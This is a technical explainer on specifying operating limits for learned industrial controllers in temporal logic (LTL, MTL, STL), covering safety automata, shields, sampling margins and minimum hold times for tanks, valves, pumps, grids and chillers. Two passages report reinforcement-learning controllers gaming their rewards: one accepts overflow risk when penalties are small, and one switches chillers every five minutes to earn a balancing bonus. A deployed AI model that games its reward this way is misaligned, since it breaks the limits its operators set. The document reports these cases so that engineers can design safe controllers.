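# Specifying Safety Constraints for Learned Industrial Controllers in Temporal Logic

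## Operating limits, learned controllers and temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system may behave over time. Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known member, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for checking computer programs. Engineers also use it for industrial plants, because operating limits are largely statements about time, such as that the tank never overflows, the flow never exceeds the pump's rating, or the valve keeps its setting for a few seconds after every move. Software can check a record of plant operation against a limit written as a formula. With a model of the plant, it can also work out in advance which control actions could lead to a breach. This second use matters most for learned controllers, because no engineer has read through their decisions as one can read through written control rules.

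### The control loop and its limits

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic loop of industrial control. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which computes a command from the measurement and a target value, the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command on the physical process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. Each round takes from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that one controller picks the set points that others follow. The plant is the physical process under control, together with its tanks, pumps, valves and sensors.

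Three kinds of limit are common. A level bound keeps a stored quantity between two values. For example, a hot water tank that holds 100 litres must neither overflow nor run dry. A flow bound caps a rate, so a heating pump rated for 30 litres a minute should not pump more than that. A minimum hold time is the shortest time an actuator must keep a setting after changing to it. Air conditioning has one because compressors wear out if they start and stop too often. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cooling system for large buildings in which the chillers (the machines that cool the water) may not turn on and off more than once every 2 hours.

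A hold time limits only the controller's own commands, so the controller can respect it by withholding any command that would come too early. A limit on the water level is harder to respect, because the level depends on how much water people draw off and how fast the valve actually lets water in, as well as on the controller's commands to the valve. The system built by Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on sensor readings, which it could respect only as far as it could predict the plant's behavior.

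### Learned and synthesised controllers

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the learning program, called the agent, receives the state (a description of the plant based on what its sensors show), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many steps it builds up a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that aims to maximize the expected total reward. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, so it sometimes chooses actions that don't look best on current estimates, which is called exploration.

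In Luo and colleagues' system, each time step lasted 5 minutes. The state consisted of 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, and the action consisted of 12 settings. The reward was the negative of the energy the cooling plant used in those 5 minutes. In three-month tests at each of two sites, the learned controller alternated daily with hand-written rules and used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, which seems right.

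Controller synthesis starts from a model of the plant and a specification. An algorithm computes a controller, if one exists, under which every behaviour that the model permits satisfies the specification. This requires no trial on the real plant, but the guarantee is only as good as the model. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a faithful and sufficiently precise model is difficult to obtain in practice and makes the computation heavy. Luo and colleagues chose learning partly because it does not require a detailed physical model of each building.

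Subtracting points from the reward whenever a learned controller breaks a limit is the obvious way to teach it the limit, but this cannot guarantee that the controller respects the limit during training, because the penalty comes only after the violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) adds that the guarantee is still missing once the agent has stopped exploring and takes the best action it knows. A made-up example shows one reason. Suppose that a way of filling a tank saves energy worth 1 point but has a 5% chance of causing an overflow, which carries a 10-point penalty. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, so the agent does better on average by taking the risk. Raising the penalty to 100 points removes the incentive to take this risk, but if another way of filling the tank saves the same energy with a 0.5% chance of overflow, its expected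 penalty is again only 0.5 points and the agent still benefits from choosing it. This assumes that the agent has estimated the chances correctly, which it may well not have done for rare events.

Minimum hold times can also conflict with a controller's objective. Alechina and Logan note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that closing a valve as soon as possible may save energy but violate the rule that protects the valve from wear. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) treats frequent chiller switching as a weighted soft constraint in the reward. Such a weight makes switching less frequent but does not set a minimum time between switches.

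A more careful variant removes the limit from the reward and sets a separate bound on the expected total amount of violation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object in *RECREG* that this enforces safety only on average. A tank allowed an average of 0.01 overflows a day can flood once every hundred days and still meet its bound. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to choose penalty values. Their controller instead discards actions that a learned model predicts would breach a limit. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as well as the hand-written rules did.

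### Traces and formulas

A limit can be stated separately from the reward as a formula in linear temporal logic, which is true or false of a trace. A trace lists, step by step, which atomic propositions hold. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a single instant, such as "the valve is open". Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, defines traces as infinite sequences, assuming that the system never stops. The choice of propositions determines how much detail a trace records. If the only proposition about the tank is "the level is above 90 litres", the trace is the same whether the tank holds 91 litres or 99.

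LTL takes the ordinary connectives of logic (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if-then) and adds operators for time:

- X p holds if p holds at the next step.
- G p holds if p holds now and at every later step.
- F p holds if p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q holds if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Take a tank with readings one minute apart.

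| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in litres | 88 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| *high* (level above 90) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| *open* (inflow valve open) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The formula G(*high* → X ¬*open*) requires that whenever the level is high, the valve is closed one step later. The valve is closed at steps 2 and 3, so X ¬*open* holds at steps 1 and 2, which are the only steps at which the level is high. The implication therefore holds at both. It also holds at steps 0, 3 and 4, where the level is not high, because an implication with a false first half counts as true. But G also covers every later step, and the plant keeps running, so after five steps one can conclude only that the limit has held so far.

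If the valve is still open at step 2, then X ¬*open* fails at step 1, where the level is high. The whole formula is then false, whatever happens from step 3 onwards.

The original trace also satisfies F ¬*open*, since the valve is closed at step 2. It satisfies *open* U *high* because the level is high at step 1 and the valve is open at step 0, the only earlier step.

LTL measures time in steps. At 5-minute steps, the two-hour rule for chillers spans 24 steps, and an engineer who writes it with X operators has to rewrite it if the sampling rate changes. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators. With time in minutes, G(*high* → F[0,10] ¬*high*) requires every high level to come down within 10 minutes. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the intervals but replaces the true-or-false propositions with inequalities on measured signals, so G[0,60](flow ≤ 30) caps the flow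 at 30 litres a minute for the next hour. Because the formula contains the threshold, one can compute from the signal by how much a trace satisfies or violates the limit. This number is called the robustness value. Full MTL over infinite timed behaviours is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any behaviour satisfies it. With a fixed time step, though, a bounded interval can be written in plain LTL. At one step a second, for example, F[0,2] p is p ∨ X p ∨ X X p.

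### Safety properties and safety automata

Most of a plant's limits are requirements called safety properties. Katoen cites Leslie Lamport's 1977 slogan for them, "something bad never happens". Goodall and Belardinelli define a safety property exactly, as one for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. A bad prefix is a finite opening stretch of a trace that no continuation can bring back into line with the property. In the valve example, the bad prefix was complete at step 2, when the valve was open.

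Without a deadline, the rule that a high level must come down, G(*high* → F ¬*high*), is a liveness property, meaning that it requires something good to happen eventually. It is not a safety property, because however long the level has stayed high, it may still come down later, so no finite record can show a violation. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes it a safety property, since a level that stays high past the deadline violates the rule. Koenighofer and colleagues likewise classify "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property. Katoen notes that a system can easily satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, so software engineers usually add a liveness property to force some progress. In a plant, even doing nothing can violate a safety property, since a tank with its inlet shut may run dry.

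The simplest safety properties are invariants, which are conditions on a single instant that must hold at every instant. "The level of the tank never falls below 1 litre", an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, is an invariant, and the current reading is enough to catch a violation. Their other example, "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds", is a safety property but not an invariant. A closed valve violates it only if the valve opened less than three seconds earlier, which the current reading does not show. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) contains about the smallest possible example of such a property: a sequence of zeros and ones consists only of zeros or only of ones. If 0 stands for closed and 1 for open, this describes a valve that must never move. Either setting is allowed, but once a 0 and a 1 appear next to each other, no later reading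 can undo the violation.

Katoen's example is a cash machine that may pay out only after someone has entered a correct PIN. The formula ¬*pay* U *pin* is too strong for this rule, because U requires someone to enter the PIN eventually, so a machine that nobody ever uses would violate it. Alechina and Logan use a fragment of LTL that avoids this problem. It has X and G but neither F nor U, and negation applies only to atomic propositions. Every formula in the fragment is a safety property, and the three-second rule for the valve can be written in it.

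Rules that need memory are a particular problem for learned controllers, because many of these controllers choose each action from the current state alone. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that for properties more complex than invariants, such a policy may be unable to reach the required level of safety, or may perform worse than necessary. A safety automaton can supply the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine with a set of states Q, a start state q₀, an alphabet Σ of possible inputs (plant readings and controller actions), a function δ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set F of safe states within Q. A trace satisfies the property exactly when the machine, reading the trace from q₀, visits only states in F. One can merge the states outside F into a single error state that the machine never leaves.

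For the three-second rule, with one step a second and a valve that starts out closed, five states are enough:

| Current state | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open 1 s | Closed |
| Open 1 s | Open 2 s | Error |
| Open 2 s | Open 3 s or more | Error |
| Open 3 s or more | Open 3 s or more | Closed |
| Error | Error | Error |

The inputs closed, open, open, closed take the machine through "Closed", "Open 1 s" and "Open 2 s" to "Error". If the input had stayed open for one more second before the final closed, the machine would have returned to "Closed".

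Algorithms can build such an automaton from any safety formula in LTL, but Alechina and Logan give its size as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is a good reason to keep formulas short. The meaning of an accepting state also varies between papers. Goodall and Belardinelli use an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so its accepting states are unsafe, whereas the accepting states in Alshiekh and colleagues' version are safe.

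A learned controller that receives the automaton's state along with the sensor readings has the memory it needs to follow the rule, but nothing yet forces it to do so. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a shield, which they compute in advance from the safety automaton and a coarse model of the plant. The shield blocks or replaces every action after which the controller could no longer be guaranteed to avoid the error state. This guarantee holds only for plant behaviour that the model allows.

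## Writing level and flow limits, and allowing for sampling and sensor error

A threshold turns a sensor reading into a statement that is true or false, which can then be used in a temporal-logic formula. In STL, every basic statement has the form g(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the measured values and g is a function the engineer picks (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026, *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*). For example, suppose a tank holds 100 litres and must always contain at least 1 litre. The proposition *below_top* is then 100 − level ≥ 0, and *above_bottom* is level − 1 ≥ 0. Both must hold at all times, which is written as the invariant G(*below_top* ∧ *above_bottom*).

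In *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, Fainekos and Pappas (2007) treat a proposition as a label for a region of signal values, such as room temperatures between 20 and 25 degrees. This is equivalent, and a region is convenient when a limit involves two quantities at once.

The function g also gives the robustness value. At 96 litres, 100 − level is 4 and level − 1 is 95. The operator ∧ takes the smaller of the two, which is 4. G takes the smallest value over the whole trace, and F takes the largest. A tank whose level ranges from 12 to 96 litres over a day therefore meets its limit with a robustness value of 4.

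All of this refers to the true level at every instant, but a controller has only readings, which arrive at intervals and are slightly inaccurate. For flows, one must also first decide whether a statement is a limit.

### Flow limits and flow ranges

Suppose a controller sets the speed of a heating pump rated for 30 litres a minute. G(*pump flow* ≤ 30) is then a requirement, because the controller could violate it and must not. Suppose also that the household never draws more than 20 litres of hot water a minute. G(*draw* ≤ 20) has the same form, but it is an assumption, because it is a claim about the plant and the controller has no influence on it. The engineer wants to prove that the requirements hold whenever the assumptions do.

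If the household's range is listed among the requirements, the synthesis algorithm must find a controller that keeps the draw at or below 20 litres a minute. No controller can limit the household's draw, so the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it against every behaviour the plant model allows. The opposite mistake, listing the pump's rating among the assumptions, is easier to miss because the algorithm may return a controller instead of reporting an error. That controller may run the pump at 40 litres a minute and still satisfy the specification, because exceeding the pump's rating makes the assumption false.

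Some equipment needs both a requirement and an assumption. The controller opens and closes the inflow valve, so "the valve is closed whenever the level is above 95 litres" is a requirement. The flow through an open valve depends on the mains pressure, so "an open valve lets in between 2 and 3 litres a minute" is an assumption.

Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2025), in *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems*, separate the limits the controller must meet from the assumptions about the system. In their running example, the controller must keep a pendulum's angle within 0.2 radians of upright and its own torque within 2 newton metres. They assume that outside disturbances are at most 0.5 newton metres and that the effects of gravity and inertia, whose exact values the controller does not know, are bounded.

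An assumption *a* and a requirement *r* can be combined in the safety property ¬(*a* U (*a* ∧ ¬*r*)), which forbids any step at which the requirement fails although the assumption has held up to and including that step. Let *a* stand for "the draw is at most 20 litres a minute" and *r* for "the level is at least 1 litre". If the tank runs dry at noon and nobody has drawn more than 10 litres a minute, the formula is violated at once, regardless of later draws. The simpler formula G *a* → G *r* is not a safety property. After the tank runs dry, someone may draw 25 litres a minute in the evening, which would make G *a* false and the whole formula true. No finite record can therefore show a violation, so a safety automaton cannot detect one.

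### Limits with a grace period

Some limits allow a short excess. Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications*, study a power grid with a learned controller that can change how the lines are connected. Every D minutes the controller reads the production and consumption of power, the load on each line and the current connections, and then chooses an action. To prevent overheating, no line may be overloaded for more than k minutes. In MTL the rule is

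G(*overload* → F[0,k] ¬*overload*).

This has the same form as the ten-minute rule for a high water level, and would also suit a pump whose manufacturer allows it to briefly exceed its rated flow.

The rule is about continuous time, but the controller sees the grid only once every D minutes, and methods for computing shields generally start from LTL. With k = 10 and D = 5, ten minutes are two steps, so a direct translation of F[0,10] ¬*overload* is

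¬*overload* ∨ X ¬*overload* ∨ X X ¬*overload*.

This is too weak. Suppose the samples at minutes 0 and 5 show an overload and those at minutes −5 and 10 do not. These samples satisfy the formula, but the overload may have lasted almost 15 minutes, from just after minute −5 to just before minute 10.

Cheng and colleagues use a stronger formula:

G(*overload* → (¬*overload* ∨ X ¬*overload* ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ ¬*overload*)), with n = ⌊k/D⌋ − 1.

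Here Xⁿ means n X operators in a row, and ⌊k/D⌋ is k/D rounded down to a whole number. This formula omits the last sample included in the direct translation. With k = 10 and D = 5, n is 1. The first alternative, ¬*overload*, is false at any step where the line is overloaded, so the formula reduces to G(*overload* → X ¬*overload*), which requires an overload seen at one sample to be gone at the next.

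Cheng and colleagues sketch the proof as follows. If the sample at time t is the first to show an overload, the overload began after the previous sample, which was taken at t − D. If it is gone n samples later, it lasted less than nD + D minutes. With n = ⌊k/D⌋ − 1, this bound is at most k. The formula subtracts one sample because the overload may have begun almost a full sampling period before it was detected.

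Sampling every 5 minutes can also rule out a 10-minute overload. Any 10-minute stretch contains at least two consecutive samples, so if no two consecutive samples show an overload, no overload has lasted 10 minutes. This holds without any assumption about how the grid behaves between samples.

It does make the rule stricter. An overload from half a minute before one sample to half a minute after the next lasts only 6 minutes, which the original rule allows, but it shows up at both samples and breaks the LTL formula. How much strictness the translation adds depends on the sampling period. For k = 10, the formula gives these values:

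| Sampling period | After an overloaded sample, a clear sample must follow within | Shortest overload that can break the LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 6 minutes | (no sample may show an overload) | a momentary one |

At 3 minutes, rounding takes away an extra minute because 10 is not a multiple of 3. At 6 minutes, n is zero, so the formula no longer includes a grace period.

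The strengthened formula is in the fragment that Alechina and Logan use, so it is a safety property. For k = 10 and D = 5, its automaton needs only three states: one for a clear sample, one for a first overloaded sample and one for the error.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated how often their learned controller keeps to the limit. They used statistical model checking, which simulates a system many times and uses the share of runs that satisfy a formula to estimate the probability of satisfying it. With k = 10 and D = 5, the estimated probability for the strengthened formula was 0.8912, with a target error rate of 0.001. Every run that satisfies the strengthened formula also satisfies the original rule, so 0.8912 is a lower bound on the probability that the original rule holds. That probability may be higher, because a run with a single 6-minute overload can fail the strengthened formula.

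It would be a weak guarantee for a real grid all the same.

As many as 11% of runs might contain an overload of more than 10 minutes. Cheng and colleagues do not give the length of a run, and a probability of 0.89 per day is a much weaker guarantee than 0.89 per year. The estimate also depends on their model of production and consumption. They leave building shields to future work.

Their other rule, which has no grace period, is that no consumer may suffer a blackout at any time. The formula is G ¬*blackout*, both in continuous time and on samples. For this rule, the step from samples to continuous time does need an assumption about the plant, because a two-minute blackout can begin and end between two samples. Cheng and colleagues assume that recovery from a blackout always takes longer than k minutes. Since k is larger than D, every blackout then lasts through at least one sample. The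 proof needs only that recovery takes longer than D. They call the assumption reasonable, and for a power grid it probably is. It would be a poor assumption for a tank, since an overflow can end after ten seconds if someone opens a tap.

Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, need a similar assumption for all MTL formulas without nested temporal operators. After every change, all propositions must keep their truth values for at least one sampling period. Otherwise a proposition could be false at every sample but true in between. Under this assumption, sampling shifts each end of a time interval by at most one period. For example, if samples are a minute apart and, on the samples, *p* always occurs between 2 and 5 minutes from now, then in continuous time *p* is certain only to occur between 1 and 6 minutes from now. Cheng and colleagues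 lose a sample to the same allowance as the extra minute at the upper end. If *p* instead holds throughout minutes 2 to 5 on the samples, it is certain to hold only throughout minutes 3 to 4 in continuous time.

The assumption is hard to defend for a threshold on a noisy signal, because a level that hovers around a 90-litre threshold may cross it many times a minute.

### Margins for level bounds

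For a tank, a bound on how fast the level changes is easier to justify than a minimum duration, because water enters and leaves through pipes of limited capacity. One can use this bound to calculate a margin, which is how far inside the physical limit the checked limit has to lie.

Let r be the fastest rate at which the level can rise, D the sampling period and e the largest possible sensor error. If the sensor shows y litres, the true level is at most y + e. Before the next reading it can rise by at most rD. The level therefore stays at or below the physical limit L until the next reading if

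y ≤ L − (rD + e).

The margin is rD + e. For a lower limit, the fastest rate of fall replaces r, and the margin is added to the limit.

Suppose the inflow is at most 3 litres a minute, the household draws at most 20, readings arrive every minute and the sensor is off by at most half a litre. The upper margin is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 litres, so the 100-litre limit becomes a reading of at most 96.5. The lower margin is 20 + 0.5 = 20.5 litres, so the 1-litre limit becomes a reading of at least 21.5. With readings 5 minutes apart, the upper limit would fall to 84.5 litres and the lower one would rise to 101.5, so no reading could satisfy both. Both margins also depend on the assumed maximum flows, so the lower one is too small if someone draws 25 litres a minute.

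This margin is for a check that looks only at the current reading. A shield also picks actions that will keep the next reading within the checked limits. The case still to be covered is one where the level leaves the limits after one good reading and returns before the next. For example, a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres and takes in 3 litres a minute through an open valve. It is full after 20 seconds and spills half a litre over the next 10. Then someone draws 6 litres a minute for half a minute with the valve still open, so the next reading is 98.5 and neither reading shows the overflow.

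If the level rises at rate r and falls at rate s, and has to be back where it started after D minutes, it gets furthest by rising for sD/(r + s) minutes and falling for the rest, which takes it a distance of rsD/(r + s). With r = 3, s = 20 and D = 1, this is about 2.6 litres, and the limit is the same at the bottom of the tank. The lower limit in the formula could then be a reading of 4.1 litres instead of 21.5. The shield would still have to keep the level well above 4.1 litres, because the household can draw 20 litres before the next reading, but it would use the plant model to do so, and the engineer would not have to build the distance into the formula.

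If the level moves in only one direction between two samples, it stays between the true levels at those samples. When both are within the limits, so is every level in between, and the margin shrinks to the sensor error e. The level moves in only one direction if the valve moves only at sampling times and, when open, always lets in at least as much water as the household can draw. It then never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed. The example does not meet this condition, since the household can draw 20 litres a minute and the valve lets in only 3. A valve that reacts late can also make the level change direction between samples.

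In formulas with an implication, allowing for sensor error can move a threshold either way. In G(*high* → X ¬*open*), where *high* means a level above 90 litres, *high* triggers a duty, so it has to become true early. If the sensor error is at most half a litre, the check should count every reading above 89.5 litres as high. A proposition that fulfils a duty has to become true late. In the rule for overloaded lines, *overload* has both roles, but one threshold is enough if a line counts as overloaded when its reading exceeds the limit minus the sensor error. Every sample taken during a real overload then counts as overloaded, and the argument about two samples in a row still holds.

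Das and colleagues also tighten their specifications. They shrink the region the system must stay in and any region it must reach, and they enlarge the regions it must avoid. Their margin covers a different error, the distance between the real system and a moving reference point. One controller plans the point's movement, and a second keeps the system within a fixed distance of it at all times, including between samples. For the pendulum this distance is 0.018 radians, so the reference point must stay within 0.182 radians of upright to keep the pendulum itself within 0.2. They warn that too large a distance can make the task impossible, as happened to the tank with readings 5 minutes apart.

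The margin formula is often useless for flow limits. A pump that goes from standstill to 30 litres a minute in two seconds changes its flow by 15 litres a minute each second, so even with one reading a second, the margin would take up half of the limit of 30 litres a minute. If the controller sets the pump's speed, it is better to cap that setting, with an allowance for how accurately the pump follows it.

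### Timed formulas with margins

Fainekos and Pappas extend the margin to formulas with time intervals. They use metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a version of MTL without single-point intervals. Their method first tightens the formula by shrinking the interval of each F operator and widening that of each G operator by one sampling period at each end. It then computes the robustness value of the tightened formula on the samples. If this value exceeds the most the signal can change within one sampling period, the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

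One of their examples is the signal sin t + sin 2t, which changes by at most 3 per unit of time. The formula requires that whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it drops to −1 or below between π and 2π time units later. With samples 0.2 apart, the signal can change by at most 0.6 between samples. The robustness value is 0.7428, which is greater than 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies the formula.

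In another example, the signal includes noise of up to 0.1 and is sampled every 0.5 time units. The allowance is then 3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, and the robustness value of 1.7372 only just exceeds it. The noise counts twice because it is part of the signal, so it can lower the value at the sample and raise it a moment later. The sensor error in the tank's margin counts once because it affects only the reading, not the water level.

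If the robustness value is too small, the continuous signal may or may not satisfy the formula, and Fainekos and Pappas suggest sampling faster. Their method also needs a sampling period that is short compared with the intervals in the formula. Less than a third of the shortest interval is enough, which for a 10-minute grace period means less than 3 minutes 20 seconds. With a 5-minute sampling period, the tightened interval shrinks to a single point and the method no longer applies. The formula of Cheng and colleagues works with a 5-minute period and needs no bound on how fast the load changes, but it covers only rules of the grace-period form.

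Fainekos and Pappas also point out that a single worst-case rate for the whole signal may be too cautious. For example, a tank might lose 20 litres a minute only when every tap is open. *Decentralized Control of Multi-Agent Systems Under Acyclic Spatio-Temporal Task Dependencies* (2024) uses a margin that varies with state and time. It applies this margin to barrier functions, which are positive while the system is in its permitted region and restrict the controller's actions near the edge.

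Sampling can also break a controller's continuous-time guarantee of reaching a goal region while avoiding unsafe states, because the controller then acts on samples and holds each command until the next sample. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (2023) gives conditions under which the sampled controller still reaches the goal despite measurement error.

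Uzun and Açıkmeşe address the gap between samples at the planning stage. They add variables to the system model that track, in continuous time, how well the planned movement satisfies each part of the formula. They note that checking only at samples can be too strict as well as too lax. If an F formula comes true only between two samples, a planner that checks only the samples would reject a good plan. Their method needs a model of the dynamics, and they demonstrate it on simulated examples, including a quadrotor.

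Learned controllers often come without such a model. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) train a controller to satisfy an STL formula on a system with unknown dynamics. They turn the formula into a tube, a time-varying region chosen so that any trace that stays inside it satisfies the formula, and reward the agent for staying near the tube's centre. They assume discrete time and a controller that can measure the full state at each step. To use the method on a tank, an engineer would first have to narrow the tube by rD + e on each side, and the reward would still only encourage the agent to stay inside it.

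## Writing minimum hold times for valves, pumps and chillers

Minimum hold times range from seconds to hours. In Alshiekh and colleagues' hot water tank example, the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, by Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, describes a hydraulic oil pump that must stay on or off for at least two seconds after each switch, which is called a latency constraint in the paper. According to *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), operators should switch a chiller only every few hours, because switching causes wear and each start uses extra energy.

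A learned controller will break a minimum hold time if that increases its reward. Wong and colleagues trained several controllers in a simulated cooling plant with two chillers and five-minute time steps. An ordinary single-agent learner switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, because the reward included a bonus for using both chillers equally and rapid switching earned this bonus soonest. It ended training with a slightly higher reward than the two-level controller that Wong and colleagues recommend, which waited about four hours before changing chillers. They also tried penalties for frequent switching, but the agents then had trouble learning any meaningful behaviour.

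The current readings do not show how long ago the last switch happened, so a formula for a hold time has to link several steps of the trace.

### Counting the steps

Alshiekh and colleagues use one step per second and write the rule for closing as

G((*open* ∧ X *close*) → (XX *close* ∧ XXX *close*)),

where *open* and *close* stand for the valve's setting at a step. The first half is true at step t if the valve is open at t and closed at t + 1. The second half then requires the valve to be closed at t + 2 and t + 3. It mentions only two steps, but the valve is already closed at t + 1, which makes three. The valve may open again at t + 4, three seconds after it closed.

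The rule for opening is the mirror image:

G((*close* ∧ X *open*) → (XX *open* ∧ XXX *open*)).

Without a minimum hold time, the valve could open for a single second and close again. For a hold of n steps, the second half of each formula runs from XX to Xⁿ.

Here are two traces, one that satisfies both formulas and one that does not:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
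| Allowed | open | closed | closed | closed | open | open | open |
| Forbidden | open | closed | closed | open | any | any | any |

In the allowed trace, the closing rule applies at step 0 and requires a closed valve at steps 2 and 3. The opening rule applies at step 3 and requires an open valve at steps 5 and 6. In the forbidden trace, the closing rule also applies at step 0, but the valve is open at step 3. No later step can repair this violation, so steps 0 to 3 are a bad prefix.

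Three steps last three seconds if the trace records the controller's commands and the valve keeps each command until the next step. If the trace instead records position readings from a valve that can move between readings, three closed readings in a row guarantee only a little over two seconds, because the valve may have closed just before the first and opened just after the third. For a hold time of H seconds and a step of D seconds, the formula must therefore cover H/D commands, rounded up, or one more than that number of readings. The formula for overloaded power lines had to drop a sample instead of adding one because it set a maximum duration, not a minimum.

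Position readings can also make the formula hold however often the valve moves. Many valves have one sensor for fully open and another for fully closed, and neither is on while the valve is moving. If the move takes longer than one step, there is always a reading between *open* and *close* at which both are false, so the condition *open* ∧ X *close* is never true. Writing the condition as ¬*close* ∧ X *close* avoids this problem. This version also works for a pump with several speeds, with one formula for each speed.

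### The automaton as a pair of counters

The five-state automaton for the three-second rule counted only how long the valve had been open. Checking both formulas also requires counting how long it has been closed, so the safe states are now "Open 1", "Open 2", "Open 3 or more", "Closed 1", "Closed 2" and "Closed 3 or more". Switching the valve at a count of 3 or more leads to a count of 1 for the other setting, and switching it earlier leads to the error state.

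In the forbidden trace, the automaton goes through "Open 3 or more", "Closed 1" and "Closed 2" to the error state. The count is already 3 at step 0, when the trace contains only one open step, because the formulas restrict the valve only after a change that appears in the trace. An automaton that matches the formulas exactly therefore has to treat the first setting as already held for at least three steps.

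This leaves a gap at the start. Suppose that the valve opens half a second before the controller restarts and the trace begins. The controller may close it at step 1, after it has been open for only a second and a half, without violating either formula. One can close the gap by starting the count at 1, as if the valve had just moved. In LTL, this adds a condition on the first three steps:

(*open* → (X *open* ∧ XX *open*)) ∧ (*close* → (X *close* ∧ XX *close*)).

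This delays switching by up to three seconds after every restart, which hardly matters for a valve. A chiller with a two-hour hold would be unable to switch for two hours, so it is better to store the time of its last switch in memory that survives a restart.

Cassez and colleagues deal with another form of this gap. Their pump supplies a machine that repeats a 20-second cycle, and they compute a control strategy for one cycle and repeat it. A switch at the end of one cycle could come too close to a switch at the start of the next, so they do not let the pump start during the first two seconds of a cycle. They note in a footnote that this is slightly stricter than the pump requires.

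### Conditions on the past

One can also write a hold time as a condition for each action that looks back instead of ahead. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, do this with a past-time version of LTL, in which Y *p* means that *p* was true at the previous step. The controller may choose to open the valve only if

*close* → (Y *close* ∧ YY *close*).

If the valve is closed now, it must also have been closed at the two steps before. The controller can check this from a few stored values. The start of the trace requires no separate rule, because the first step has no previous step and Y *close* is therefore false there. A valve that starts out closed cannot open until the trace contains three closed steps.

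Varricchione and colleagues prove that such past-time conditions can restrict a controller in every way that a shield can, given the same information. However, the engineer has to write these conditions by hand, including any that require thinking ahead, whereas an algorithm computes a shield's restrictions from the formula and the plant abstraction.

Their version of the tank example shows how easily this goes wrong. They add level conditions, because a valve that must stay closed for three seconds has to close while there is still enough water in the tank. The controller may choose "close" only at 4 litres or more. Taken literally, this condition applies at every step, even when the valve is already closed. Suppose the controller closes the valve at 4 litres and the tank loses 1 litre in the next second. The controller then has no permitted action, because the level is too low to choose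 "close" again and the valve has not been closed long enough to choose "open". The level condition should apply only when the valve changes from open to closed. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, but these formulas do not ensure it. Constructing a shield does ensure it, as long as the plant behaves as the abstraction allows.

### Clocks and timed operators

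A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks. All clocks advance at the same rate, and a transition can test a clock's value or reset it to zero. The pump model of Cassez and colleagues has two states, on and off, and a clock z. Each switch resets z to zero, and the pump can switch again only when z has reached two seconds. A pump that starts at second 3 therefore can't stop until second 5. A two-hour hold would use the same states and clock, with a larger number in the test.

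In MTL, the three-second rule for closing becomes

G(↑*close* → G[0,3) *close*),

where ↑*close* is true at the moment when the valve closes. *Limited Invariance*, an entry in a collection of formula templates, gives the general rule: whenever a condition becomes true, it remains true for at least τ time units. Its example is an indicator light that has to stay on for a minimum time so that it does not flicker.

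The round bracket in [0,3) excludes step 3. At one step a second, the interval contains steps 0, 1 and 2, so the valve has to stay closed for three steps. With a square bracket, [0,3] also includes step 3, and the valve has to stay closed for four. *Property Specification Pattern Notes* uses the same convention for any part of a trace between two events, including the state that begins it but not the one that ends it.

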